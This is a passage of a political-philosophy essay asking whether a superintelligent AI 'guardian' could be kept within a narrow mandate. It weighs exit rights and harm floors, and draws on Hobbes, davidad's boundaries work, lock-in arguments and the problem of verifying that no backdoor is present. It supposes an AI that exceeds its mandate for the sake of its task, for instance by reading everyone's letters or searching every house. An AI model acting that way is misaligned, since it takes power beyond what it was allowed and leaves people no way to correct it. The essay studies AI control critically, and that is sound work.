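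Hobbes may have accepted that even an absolute sovereign has limits in practice, and refused only to call those limits legal. Hoye, replying to critics of his book *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that on Hobbes's view subjects will disobey a ruler who is openly cruel, greedy or cowardly, whether or not they have any right to.

However, people often fail to rise against rulers who mistreat them, and Zenzinger's criticism of Hampton suggests why. Hampton's explanation of the war of all against all relies on some people being short-sighted. Some don't realise they will have to deal with the same neighbours again, and others care too little about the future for it to matter. Zenzinger doubts that such people could cooperate well enough to choose a ruler or give him power. They would probably be no better at removing one, because rebels face danger immediately, while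 any benefit comes years later.

### When a ruler does better to hold back

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explains when the threat of resistance is strong enough to work. He argues that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. They will do so if citizens react together when an official oversteps. Citizens find this difficult because they differ in what they want and what they stand to lose. In his model, a ruler can survive with the support of one group, so he can rob another and share the proceeds with those who don't resist.

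A small calculation shows how much resistance a limit needs. It is a simplification of Weingast's point, not his own model, and the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a self-interested ruler gains G if he oversteps and gets away with it, and loses L if people punish him. If the chance of punishment is p, his expected gain is (1 − p)G and his expected loss is pL. He will hold back only if

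pL ≥ (1 − p)G,

which is the same as p ≥ G / (G + L). Let G be 1 and L be 4, because losing a throne is worse than missing a chance to steal. Then p must be at least 1/5, or 0.2. So the people do not have to be certain to rise, or even likely to, as long as there is a one-in-five chance that they will rise and succeed.

With the same numbers, coordination can determine whether the ruler oversteps. Suppose that two groups must both resist to bring him down, and that each has a 0.4 chance of resisting. If they decide independently, the chance that both resist is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the ruler oversteps. If a well-known constitution leads them to make the same decision, the chance is 0.4 and he holds back. Each group is as likely to resist as before, but they have agreed in advance on what counts as overstepping, and each can expect the other to act when it happens.

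Law might work this way even without a ruler. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe law that ordinary people enforce by refusing to cooperate with offenders or by damaging their reputations. This requires a shared way of deciding what deserves punishment. People also need a reason to take part when the victim is somebody else, and Paul Gowder suggests one in *The logic of commitment*. Citizens who abandon the law whenever it is inconvenient can no longer rely on one another when they need the law themselves. So a merchant might join a protest over a farmer's stolen land because he expects to need the farmers' help one day.

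These arguments explain well how human government can be limited without anyone at the top having unlimited power. They rely throughout on people who can refuse, resist or punish with some chance of success.

### When nobody can punish the enforcer

The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that people will resist together multiplied by the chance that they will win if they do. A constitution raises the chance that they resist together. They will probably defeat a human ruler once nearly everyone has joined, because that includes his soldiers. But they will lose to an unbeatable guardian even if every person on Earth takes part, so better coordination barely changes p.

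As p falls, the loss needed to deter a self-interested ruler grows very quickly. With G still at 1:

| Chance of punishment (p) | Smallest loss (L) that deters overreach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 0 | No loss is large enough |

Even a threat as severe as destroying all the guardian's computers will not deter it if nobody can carry out the threat.

The other human checks fail for the same reason. In Hampton's account, holding out alone is much worse than holding out with others, which gives people a reason to look for allies. Under a guardian, allies would make no difference, because a rebellion would fail whether it had one member or eight billion. If the guardian had no officials and supplied itself, people also could not weaken it by refusing to carry out orders or withdrawing cooperation.

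A guardian that is a singleton would also have no foreign rivals to help people resist it. In chapter 29 Hobbes warns kings against giving up powers they hope to take back later, because other states will support the people who hold the kings to their promises. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. Hobbes meant this as a warning about weakness, but he was also describing how foreign support limited kings' power.

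Locke's reply is a little stronger because it concerns the right to resist. People living under an abusive guardian might still have that right, and they might be admirable for trying to resist, but their resistance would not restrain the guardian.

So the last premise is partly correct, because the chain of enforcers does end in the guardian. But this makes the guardian unlimited only if every limit needs somebody to judge and punish breaches, and that is true mainly of human rulers. Hobbes comes close to saying so in chapter 21, where he calls laws artificial chains, weak in themselves, that hold "by the danger, though not by the difficulty of breaking them". A thief can easily take a purse, so the law stops him only if he fears the punishment, whereas a strongroom physically keeps him out.

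Nobody has ever been able to build a king incapable of abusing his power, so Hobbes had good reason to think only about danger. The designers of a guardian would have to rely on difficulty instead. They cannot raise the probability of a loss (p), and raising the size of the loss (L) is useless without that, so they have to reduce the gain from overstepping (G). If p is zero, a guardian that weighs only gains and losses will hold back only if it gains nothing by overstepping. Its builders would have to give it aims that overstepping does not serve, or build it so that it cannot overstep even when doing so would serve its aims.

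Even an AI with no interest in wealth or glory might overstep because doing so could help it do its job, and that motive is harder to remove than greed. A guardian with a duty to free captives would find more of them if it read everyone's letters, and one with a duty to prevent torture might want to inspect every cellar each night. Hobbes thought a sovereign was obliged to reason this way. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says that a ruler who gives up any of his essential powers, including the final say in disputes, deserts the means to his task and therefore the task itself. A guardian that followed his advice could take over one area of life after another while wanting only to free captives and stop torture.

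To stop the guardian from exceeding its mandate, the designers would have to make it care more about those limits than about completing its task. It would have to leave some captives in cellars when finding them would exceed its mandate. Those captives would have a serious complaint, and nobody could promise them that the restraint keeping them captive would last, because everyone else would be relying on the same design. Governments could refuse to build the guardian, or take it apart during testing, while they were still stronger than it. After that, people could correct a flaw in the design only with the guardian's cooperation.

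## How much power exit rights and harm floors require

If engineers solve this problem and build a guardian that never exceeds its mandate, its defenders can say that it rules nobody because it decides so little. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* defends narrowness with the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency can force rules on smaller countries, and the essay credits its success to its narrow mandate. If activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. The comparison is imperfect because powerful countries can ignore the agency, as the essay admits, while nobody could ignore a guardian.

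In the essay's version, UniGov only has to protect the right of exit. But a woman who wants to leave her village needs more than permission to go, and whoever provides the rest may gain some power over the village. So the reply that a guardian's mandate is narrow depends on how much the guardian must control on its first day, even if that mandate never expands.

### What the proposals let a guardian do

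Alexander writes that UniGov "does very very little", but he gives it many responsibilities. If one community's carbon emissions threaten another, UniGov makes the polluting community stop, using the army if necessary. Communities may not broadcast media into a community that does not want it, or import televisions into one that has chosen to live without them. UniGov enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing" in addition to its compulsory class. It also governs a capital city that accepts anyone who comes.

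Here are its powers beside those of the two AI watchmen.

| Matter | UniGov | Neyman's watchman | Watchman on each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Stops wars; destroys cities that block exit | Stops invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism | Stops the destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering |
| Rivals | Runs an army that every community helps to fund | Blocks or audits rival ASIs | Blocks or audits rival ASIs and monitors industrial growth |
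| Resources | Limits carbon emissions | Stops premature claims to space | Protects property and limits wasteful races for territory |
| Information | Blocks unwanted media; teaches every child | Watches for threats, as unobtrusively as it can | Audits computing and other resources |
| Money | Collects taxes | May earn its own income | May collect taxes |
| Politics | Governs the capital | Prevents underhanded negotiation and early lock-in | May enforce contracts between star systems if the parties ask |

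Some of these powers concern only relations between communities, and a village could live under them for centuries without noticing. Others extend deep into a community's internal affairs. The lock-in that Neyman wants his watchman to prevent includes "entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism", so the watchman would have to judge national governments. Presumably a state that used AI to arrest every dissident would fail the test and one that used it to catch tax cheats would pass, but the watchman would also have to judge the many possible governments in between.

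If a community bans outside media, UniGov enforces the ban but also sends in a teacher to tell the children about the outside world. In the most closed communities, UniGov would therefore be almost the only source of news about anywhere else. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who the teachers would be and who would decide the curriculum. It also objects that the communities pay taxes to a government in which they seem to have no say. Anyone who wanted to build a guardian on this model would have to answer these objections, though Alexander's supporters can reply that he was describing a thought experiment.

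These powers also reopen the dispute between strict and loose definitions of harm, which the archipelago was meant to end. Alexander leaves indirect harms to each community, but they also arise between communities, as when one broadcasts a television programme that another doesn't want. UniGov avoids arguing about whether the programme is harmful by letting the receiving community decide. That would not work for carbon, because an island that wanted no warming at all could shut down every factory in the world, so somebody has to decide how much warming is too much.

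### What a person needs in order to leave

A critic can argue that even a guardian with nothing to protect except exit would need wide powers. The argument has five steps:

1. A person has a real exit right only if she could leave should she want to.
2. To do so, she has to know that other places exist, get out safely, have somewhere to go, and be safe from punishment for going.
3. Some communities will deny people each of these things.
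4. A guardian that secures them for everyone must therefore be able to overrule communities on schooling, movement, admission and discipline.
5. A power that can overrule communities on all of these governs a large part of their lives.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who wrote *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), would reject the first step. Eleven years before Alexander, he used the image of an archipelago to describe a society of many communities that tolerate one another. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, explains that Kukathas gives individuals only one fundamental right, the right to leave, and that this right only forbids forcing people to stay. In Kukathas's view, a community need not value freedom, and outsiders may not try to make it more liberal. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the view of another minority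 rights theorist, Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka values toleration because it helps people live autonomously, so he would not tolerate a community that denied girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle, so he has a reason to leave even that community alone.

Kukathas also holds that people's freedom doesn't depend on their preferences or how they came by them. A woman whose upbringing has left her with no wish to leave is still free, in his view, as long as nobody would stop her. He adds that people overrate autonomy, since many of the activities we cherish most began with a whim or an accident.

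His exit right is about as minimal as one can be, but his theory is hard to use in defence of a guardian. He says that a free society is not a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. A guardian that nobody could defeat would rank above every other authority, even if it did nothing except let people leave.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that the freedom to leave was often useless. Okin (1997), in *Multiculturalismo e femminismo*, the Italian translation of *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, points out that many traditions make it almost impossible for a woman to live independently of men, and that many women cannot afford any alternative to marriage. During the 1980s, the French government quietly let immigrants bring more than one wife into the country. It later decided to recognise only one wife per husband and treat the other marriages as void. This officially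 released women who had found polygamy unbearable, but Okin asks what was to become of them and their children. Her later article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) is about "realistic" rights of exit, which people are able to use.

Fagan takes a similar example from Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as any other Dutch wife. But Saharso found that they generally grow up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally, and that a woman gains her full standing through marriage. A wife who leaves a violent husband will probably lose her community, and her parents may refuse to take her back because of the disgrace. Fagan also asks "exit into what?", because he thinks marriage and community are so much a part of who some women are that leaving would mean becoming somebody else.

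The political philosopher Brian Barry takes a position between these two sides in *Culture and Equality* (2001), partly reprinted in Matravers and Pike's *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2003). He would allow a church to be however autocratic it chooses, provided that the worst it can do to a disobedient member is expel her. People who leave must not suffer "gratuitous losses". Barry complains that enthusiasts for diversity praise the right of exit without insisting that people be able to use it. He compares them to the makers of the Peace of Augsburg, the sixteenth-century settlement that let German princes choose their territories' religion. Subjects who disagreed could emigrate, but they first had to pay their debts to the prince, and some could not afford to.

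Barry is closer to Kukathas, however, and would probably not accept Fagan's point about identity. He argues that an opportunity is a fact about a person's situation, whatever the person believes. When the wind and tide are right, sailors have the opportunity to leave harbour, even if they stay in port because of a bad omen. By this standard, a wife who stays because she can't imagine herself unmarried has the opportunity to leave, but a wife whose husband controls all the money may not.

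For designing a guardian, I think Barry's line is roughly right for adults. A guardian can supply money and transport, but it could give people a different sense of who they are only by taking over their upbringing. The line is much less convincing for children, because the people who teach a child to fear leaving may also want her to stay.

The fourth step of the critic's argument is too strong, because a guardian could sometimes provide what a community refuses to provide. Alexander's capital takes in anyone, so UniGov never has to force another community to admit someone. A guardian could also give a penniless woman money instead of taking it from her village. Baccarini and Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that a right to exit must come with the capability to leave. A guardian with enough land and income of its own could provide much of that capability, but it could not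 free a captive without overruling her captors, or teach a sheltered child without getting her parents' cooperation or bypassing them. The argument therefore shows that real exit requires power over captors and some power over upbringing, but not that a guardian would have to run everything else.

### Protecting people who cannot ask

A harm floor raises different difficulties, because it has to protect people who never contact the guardian. Even a strict reading of harm would require intervening in families. Barry notes that any state with a duty to prevent death and injury has to overrule some parents, such as those who refuse life-saving treatment for a child or have a daughter's genitals cut. Corporal punishment is violence too, so a strict floor would also cover it unless the designers set a threshold of severity. A loose floor might also forbid an upbringing that leaves a girl unable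 to earn a living, and the guardian would then be supervising most of childhood.

Whichever reading the designers choose, the guardian has to find the victims, and a house where somebody keeps a slave may look exactly like the house next door. Forethought describes a similar problem in space. Two people in distant galaxies make a deal in which one will run computations full of pleasure and the other will run copies of the first person's mind. The two kinds of computer would probably look about the same from outside, so neither person could tell whether the other was cheating. A guardian with a duty to prevent astronomical suffering would also have to know what the computers were running.

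The guardian could search only some of the houses. Suppose it picked one in a hundred at random each year and always found a slave if there was one. A household with a slave would then have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of escaping notice for ten years. If the guardian searched one house in ten, that chance would fall to about 35%, but most innocent families would also have been searched at least once. Forethought suggests watching closely for attempts to destroy the universe and more loosely for tax evasion. Slavery falls somewhere between them, and any search rate would leave some slaves undiscovered or expose a lot of innocent people to searches, and usually both.

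### Three mandates and four people

How much a guardian has to control becomes clearer if we compare three possible mandates:

- Mandate A bars rival enforcers and mass killing.
- Mandate B adds safe passage for anyone who asks to leave.
- Mandate C adds education about other communities, protection from reprisal and a guaranteed destination.

None of the three includes a harm floor for individuals. The designers could add one to any of them, but enforcing it would require the searches just described.

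| Case | Mandate A | Mandate B | Mandate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child who has never heard of leaving | No help | No help, because she doesn't know to ask | Learns about other places in a class |
| An adult who would forfeit all her property | No help | Gets out with nothing | Gets out with a share of the property or a grant |
| A person no community will admit | No help | Can leave but has nowhere to go | Gets a place to live |
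| A region that wants to secede | May not fight for independence | Residents can leave, but without the land | Residents also get help with resettling |
| What the guardian must control | Armies, dangerous weapons and powerful AI | Also anyone who holds a person against her will | Also part of schooling, some property disputes and a place to put people |

Mandate B adds more to mandate A than it seems to, because the guardian has to decide which imprisonments to respect. If it flies out every prisoner who asks to leave, no community can imprison a murderer. If it leaves all prisoners where they are, a village can make leaving the faith a crime and legally lock up a daughter who leaves it. The guardian therefore has to review the criminal law of every community on Earth, which takes far more power than opening gates, though still much less than governing. Soldiers who want to desert and parents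 fighting over custody of a child would raise similar problems.

#### The child

A guardian under mandate B might try to help the child by asking everybody, once a year, whether they want to leave. But she would learn from the question that leaving is possible, so the guardian would have begun educating her. It would also have to decide whose answers count. A nine-year-old who is angry about his bedtime may sincerely ask to leave, and if the guardian refuses, it has taken a position on how much authority parents have.

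Under mandate C, much depends on how long the lesson is. It takes a few minutes to tell children that other communities exist and where to find the nearest embassy. Alexander wants the class to give them "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world", which would take much longer and require the guardian to decide which of their parents' beliefs count as brainwashing. The short lesson is far easier to defend but would do less. The Hindustani wives Saharso describes had a legal right to divorce, but it did not give them a practical way to leave. Halley goes further in *Culture Constrains*, arguing that raising a child implants a culture in her. If so, a short lesson from a stranger would do little to undo it.

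#### The adult with property

Canadian courts have dealt with a real version of the second case. The Hutterites are Christians who live in colonies that own everything in common. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by expelled members for a share of their colony's assets. If a hundred people own a farm worth $10 million and twenty leave with equal shares, the colony must raise $2 million and may have to sell a fifth of its land. A guardian that enforced such payments would make common ownership risky everywhere, but if it enforced none, someone who had worked on the farm for thirty years would have to start again with nothing. Halley notes that communal land can stop poor members from leaving, and they are often the people who most need to leave.

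It is hard to say whether this loss is gratuitous in Barry's sense, because the member never owned the land individually, and the colony may keep it to survive rather than to punish her. A grant from the guardian's own funds would avoid the question and leave the colony's property alone, but the guardian would need a source of money. The grant also would not replace her family and friends. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) warns that relying on exit is likely to cause vulnerable people further emotional and financial distress.

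Alexander also worries that leaving might be too easy for some people. Parents might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children have grown up, leaving others to pay for the next generation. UniGov would discourage this by imposing higher taxes on people who move "maliciously". It would have to distinguish them from people who left because they were miserable, such as the lesbian daughter, who may also have gone to an excellent school. A guardian that followed Alexander would therefore protect some people who leave from losing money and make others pay, depending on their motives.

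#### The person nobody will admit

Communities that choose their own members will turn some people away. They might refuse a man with a history of violence, or a sick old woman whose care would cost more than she could pay. Under Mandate B, such people could leave their community but would have nowhere to go. Kukathas (2013) acknowledges in *Exit, freedom and gender* that a right of exit depends partly on the society a person wants to enter.

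The philosopher Michael Otsuka avoids the difficulty by imagining a huge archipelago with more habitable islands than anyone needs. According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), he wants to show that if people had real alternatives and still chose to live under oppressive or hierarchical laws, respect for their choices would require us to accept those societies as legitimate. This seems right to me, at least for adults. But where good land is scarce and nobody else will take her, a woman's decision to stay in her village is very weak evidence that she accepts its rules.

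On a crowded planet, a guardian under mandate C would therefore need its own city or a willing host community. If it governed the city itself, it would have to provide police, sewers and schools, and would be an ordinary government with a very wide scope. It could avoid governing by paying an existing community to take people in, but that community could raise its price or withdraw. The guardian would then have to force somebody to admit people or break its promise to them.

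#### The region

None of the three mandates gives a region the right to secede, though one reader of *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* describes the secession of California or Texas as a move towards the archipelago. An exit right belongs to individuals, so even if five million people each took a free flight out, the land would still belong to the government they had left. To protect secession, a guardian would have to decide what counts as a region and what happens to the minority who want to stay, and would soon have to draw borders.

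Mandate A still affects the dispute. If neither side may fight a war, the national government's police and tax collectors stay where they are, and the region remains in the country until the government lets it go. A reader of Neyman's post points out that war is currently the last resort in international politics, so if war is banned, whatever replaces it as the last resort becomes extremely important. The reader suggests keeping present property rights, without war, at least on Earth. That seems like a reasonable way to prevent land grabs, but it favours whoever holds the land when the guardian starts operating.

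### Accepting less protection

Defenders of a narrow guardian can choose mandate A or B and admit that some people will remain trapped. Kukathas would leave communities alone for the sake of toleration. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues, more practically, that a central power with an urgent task should not have lesser ones to distract it. A guardian with fewer duties also has fewer chances to do harm by mistake. One that taught something false in a compulsory class would teach it to every child in the world. Governments might also let a machine stop engineered plagues even if they would never let it teach their children.

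People could fill some of the gaps. Under mandate B, charities could tell people about other places, and friendly countries could take them in, as some countries already do with refugees. This help would be uneven, because a closed community could keep the charities out and friendly countries could stop accepting people. But humans would make the most disputed decisions, and other people could argue with them or vote them out.

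A less obvious cost of mandate A is that it could deprive some people of their best chance of rescue. In the nineteenth century, the British navy stopped slave ships, including foreign ones, and freed many of the people on board. A guardian that barred rival enforcers might have to stop a navy from doing this, while its own mandate gave it no duty to free anyone. It would also prevent an armed uprising of slaves if the fighting threatened to become mass killing. The people who lost their chance of rescue would get only protection from catastrophe in return. That protection may be worth more to them, but they would have a fair claim to at least a way out. Mandate B therefore seems to me a better minimum than mandate A, despite the trouble over prisoners.

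A narrower mandate would not make the guardian any less supreme. Even under mandate A, it has to be able to defeat every army and stop anyone from building an AI that could defeat it. It also has to find people making engineered viruses, perhaps in a small laboratory, and Forethought thinks its own watchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. The teachers, grants and city of refuge in mandate C would give the guardian more to decide but add little to the force it already needs. So the defenders' bargain reduces how much of life the guardian governs, but the people whom the bargain leaves trapped still live under a power that nobody can overrule.

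## Whether an AI can be bound by rules it cannot change

Narrowing the guardian's mandate does not reduce its power, so its defenders need a reply about the power itself. Their best reply is that a machine might be bound in ways a king cannot. A king keeps to his limits only while he chooses to or while somebody can make him. Engineers might build a guardian that could not leave its mandate, or that had no motive to. The guardian would still be the final enforcer, but because it would be a mechanism, nobody would live at the mercy of another's will.

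Hobbes thought that nobody can bind himself, and he was right about promises. If Ann promises herself that she will give up wine, she can release herself from the promise whenever she wants a drink.

But people also bind themselves with devices. A bank manager who sets a time lock on the vault in the evening cannot release herself from it before morning, even if a robber threatens her. Ann's case has another weakness, because she will break her promise only if she wants wine. If she lost the taste for it, she would never drink again, even though nothing would be stopping her.

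A guardian's builders would bind it, so it would not even have to bind itself. The builders would hold the final power if they could still release the guardian, but if they gave up that ability, as the manager does until morning, nobody would hold the final power.

### Cannot overstep and will not overstep

The time lock corresponds to the claim that a guardian cannot overstep its mandate, and the lost taste for wine corresponds to the claim that it will not. These claims weaken the critic's argument in different ways.

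| What the critic says | If the guardian cannot overstep | If it could but never will |
|---|---|---|
| A limit needs someone to punish breaches | False, because breaches are impossible | False in practice, because it needs no deterrent |
| Whoever can bind himself can release himself | False | True, but it will never want to |
| The chain ends in a power without limits | False | True of what it can do, false of what it does |
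| People live under a power that could interfere with them at will | False outside the mandate | Disputed |

Proponents of a guardian with general abilities and narrow goals can claim only that it will not overstep, though they would like to claim that it cannot. A machine that did nothing except melt uranium enriched beyond a certain level could not tax anyone or close a church. But a guardian that frees captives has to search, plan, persuade and fight, and these abilities have other uses. For example, an AI that can find a hidden captive can also find a hidden dissident.

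It is harder to say whether that is enough to end domination. Theorists of domination often point out that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The kind master is dangerous partly because he may lose his temper or leave the estate to a cruel son, and a guardian whose aims never changed would pose neither risk. But people would still have good reason to fear what it could do, and they would be relying entirely on the builders being right about its aims.

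So a third claim also matters, that outsiders can verify that the guardian will not overstep. Even if it is true, this claim refutes none of the critic's premises, because a villager who reads a proof that the guardian will never touch her church is no better able to stop the guardian. But without some such proof, she and every government that the builders ask to accept the guardian have only the builders' word that it will restrain itself.

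### Rules that work like gravity

A guardian could keep to its mandate and still control people's lives closely if it aims at results instead of setting rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) illustrates this with an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. If you had stayed in bed, it would have given you the whole million, so your effort made no difference to the result, even though you seem to have done 99.975% of the work. Another AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you earn, so you end up with $1,999,750. It gives you four thousand times as much as the first AI but controls you less, because every dollar you earn adds to your total.

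Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of superhuman AI, came to the idea through the rule that courts follow earlier decisions. The rule had seemed absurd to him, since engineers do not treat old designs as binding. He changed his mind when he learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can make contracts and plan their lives. His model is gravity. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn to build things that fly instead of praying for it to spare an aircraft. A powerful AI might likewise give people a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough to use, and otherwise free of "meddling gods".

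A guardian that aimed at results might work out where the daughter in Alexander's story would be happiest and steer her there. Under a rule that worked like gravity, no lock would hold an adult who wanted to leave. Her village would know this in advance and could plan for it, perhaps by giving people more reasons to stay.

This is a more attractive picture than a ruler with a short list of duties, but the comparison with gravity is weak. A commenter on the essay points out that the rules people want are far more complicated than physical laws and may need an intelligence to run them, in which case people would be living in a world controlled by an alien mind. Someone replies that we predict judges quite well, though their reasoning is more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, because we reason in much the same way. They admit that this works less well for a mind cleverer than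 ours. Deciding whether a locked door holds a captive or a convicted murderer certainly looks more like judging a case than applying a physical law.

The other weakness is that gravity needs no one to enforce it. According to Herodotus, Solon gave Athens its laws and then went abroad for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal them. A guardian could not leave, because its rules would stop working without it. It would have to stay, with all its abilities, and behave as predictably as gravity. Yudkowsky's proposal describes how a good guardian would act, but readers still need a reason to think the guardian would keep acting that way.

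### Writing the limits in mathematics

Proving that the guardian will keep to its mandate requires an exact statement of that mandate. David Dalrymple (davidad) has tried to find one. In tweets from August 2022, collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he proposed a "night watchman Singleton" that would secure a basic level of safety for its citizens and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop these AIs from going to war. He warned that a single failure of the watchman's robustness would be fatal.

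He hoped to define safety through boundaries, an idea that the researcher Andrew Critch had developed. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch's definition, the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence round a family's yard and a national border. The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside:

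P(inside | boundary, outside) = P(inside | boundary)

If you know everything that is happening at the boundary, you learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. A violation is roughly an outside influence, such as a knife but not a conversation, that gets in without going through the proper channels. This idea is promising for a guardian because an engineer could in principle define a violation without first settling what makes a life go well.

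Dalrymple also sketched a goal for the watchman. Each citizen gets two scores, one for how badly anyone violates their boundaries and one for how far they fall short of a basic share of natural resources. Each score is zero if there is no violation or shortfall, and negative otherwise. The watchman tries to raise the lowest score. Once every score is zero, it can gain nothing by doing more, unlike an AI that tries to make people as happy as possible.

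But with billions of people, someone's score will nearly always be below zero, and the sketch could then require a police state. Suppose a captive has a score of −6. By searching every house in the country, the guardian could free him sooner and raise his score to −2, but the search would give each household a score of −1. The lowest score would still rise from −6 to −2, so the formula would require the guardian to search every house.

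This was only a tweet, and *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* disagrees with tasking an AI with minimising violations. By 2024, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple described his aim as formalising injunctions against harming people or disrespecting their autonomy. An injunction on the guardian's own conduct would rule out the searches, but it would also leave the captive waiting for help.

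Protecting boundaries also leaves out many harms. A guardian that did so would save people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary. It might stop a surgeon from removing the tumour, unless someone worked out how to represent the patient's consent. Dalrymple thought that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" could do this, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics. A commenter on the compilation describes a worse case, in which an AI crosses nobody's boundary but runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops maintaining it and lets them starve.

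The commenter concludes that no finite list of rules can guarantee humanity's survival. This is a serious objection to relying on boundaries alone, and Dalrymple agrees that safety also needs other specifications, such as clean air and water. The objection is weaker against a guardian, whose proponents never promised that it would prevent everything bad, but it does show that a proof can be valid without covering every lethal threat.

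Dalrymple's larger plan came closer to an AI that cannot overstep. He wanted to keep a superintelligence in a box and take out only plans for limited tasks over a limited time, after verifying that each plan met the safety criteria. The most capable part of the system would never act on the world directly. A standing guardian would keep needing new plans, some within minutes, and its limits would be only as reliable as the box and the criteria.

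His own programme has since moved towards smaller systems. He set up Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that his leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Such a firewall cannot let through what its rules exclude, provided the hardware works and the rules are right. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

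Dalrymple now thinks the world will not coordinate in the way his original plan assumed, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an account of a 2026 interview. He expects many well-behaved AIs to prove things to one another and defend themselves together against rogue ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, though the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. His greater optimism is some comfort about AI in general, but it is not the proof that a single guardian would need.

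### Keeping the same goal for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a guardian that started out faithful to its mandate could stay faithful. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If most of the world's economic and military powers used AGI to run an institution, and gave that institution the means to defend itself, it could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a guardian's mandate. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

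Human regimes fail for reasons that need not affect machines. Foreign armies defeat them, as they defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die and their successors want something else, or soldiers change sides. An institution that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and AI staff could be ageless and loyal.

Storing the goal is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a mandate has a 1% chance of random damage each year. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of getting the wrong text is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. An institution could keep as many copies as it liked, in different parts of the world, and repair the damaged ones each year.

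Error correction preserves only the wording of the rules, and an AI still has to apply them. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in people, something it learns may change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for its judgment. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more. As a last resort, the institution could forbid any line of thought that seemed likely to change its values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

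The authors are less confident about this part than about storage. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Their argument also relies partly on the assumption that AI at about human level would be enough, so the testers could be as capable as the AI they test. That assumption fits a guardian badly, because Neyman's watchman would keep improving itself far beyond human level. Each new version would have to satisfy the less capable version before it, and a mistake at any stage could pass to all the later ones. The authors suggest using many weaker testers to check one slightly stronger AI, which might work for one small step but would have to work at every step.

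Copies protect the guardian only against errors that occur independently. If every copy starts with the same flaw, a majority vote will preserve it. Forethought's fleet of watchmen has this problem, since a single bug could affect them all. If engineers built several different designs instead, the chance that at least one was flawed would rise. If each design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, ten independent designs would have nearly a 10% chance of including a bad one. One bad watchman might be enough to let somebody destroy everything within reach.

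If the remedies did work, they would considerably weaken Hobbes's case for a sovereign. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival nations could agree on a compromise, build an AI whose goal was to uphold it, and give that AI the weapons it needed. The agreement would then have the force Hobbes thought it needed, and the AI wielding that force would want only to keep the agreement. The AI would still be unwilling to overstep rather than unable to, since the weapons would work just as well for other purposes. A dictator who wanted his own rules to last for a million years could use the same techniques.

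### What outsiders could check

The rival nations would have to know that they were getting the AI they had agreed on. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman wants the major powers to negotiate a written list of duties first. They would then need to see that the builders had trained the AI on that list and hidden no backdoor in it. He thinks it reasonable to expect something about half as good, with the powers mostly trusting the process. That much trust might be enough for a trade treaty, but here each government would be giving up its ability to resist.

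Mathematical proof could help because checking a proof is often much easier than finding it. It may take hours to find the way out of a large maze, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it leads out. Ammann wants AI to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. American and Chinese engineers could each write their own checker and run it on the same proof, so neither side would have to trust the other's AI.

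Outsiders would also need to know that the proof was about the machine in front of them, as Ammann points out. Even a correct proof about the guardian's published design would be useless if somebody had installed a different guardian. When a computer checks the proof, people have to trust the specification and its assumptions instead of the machine. Somebody still has to read those to see whether they permit, for example, a search of every house.

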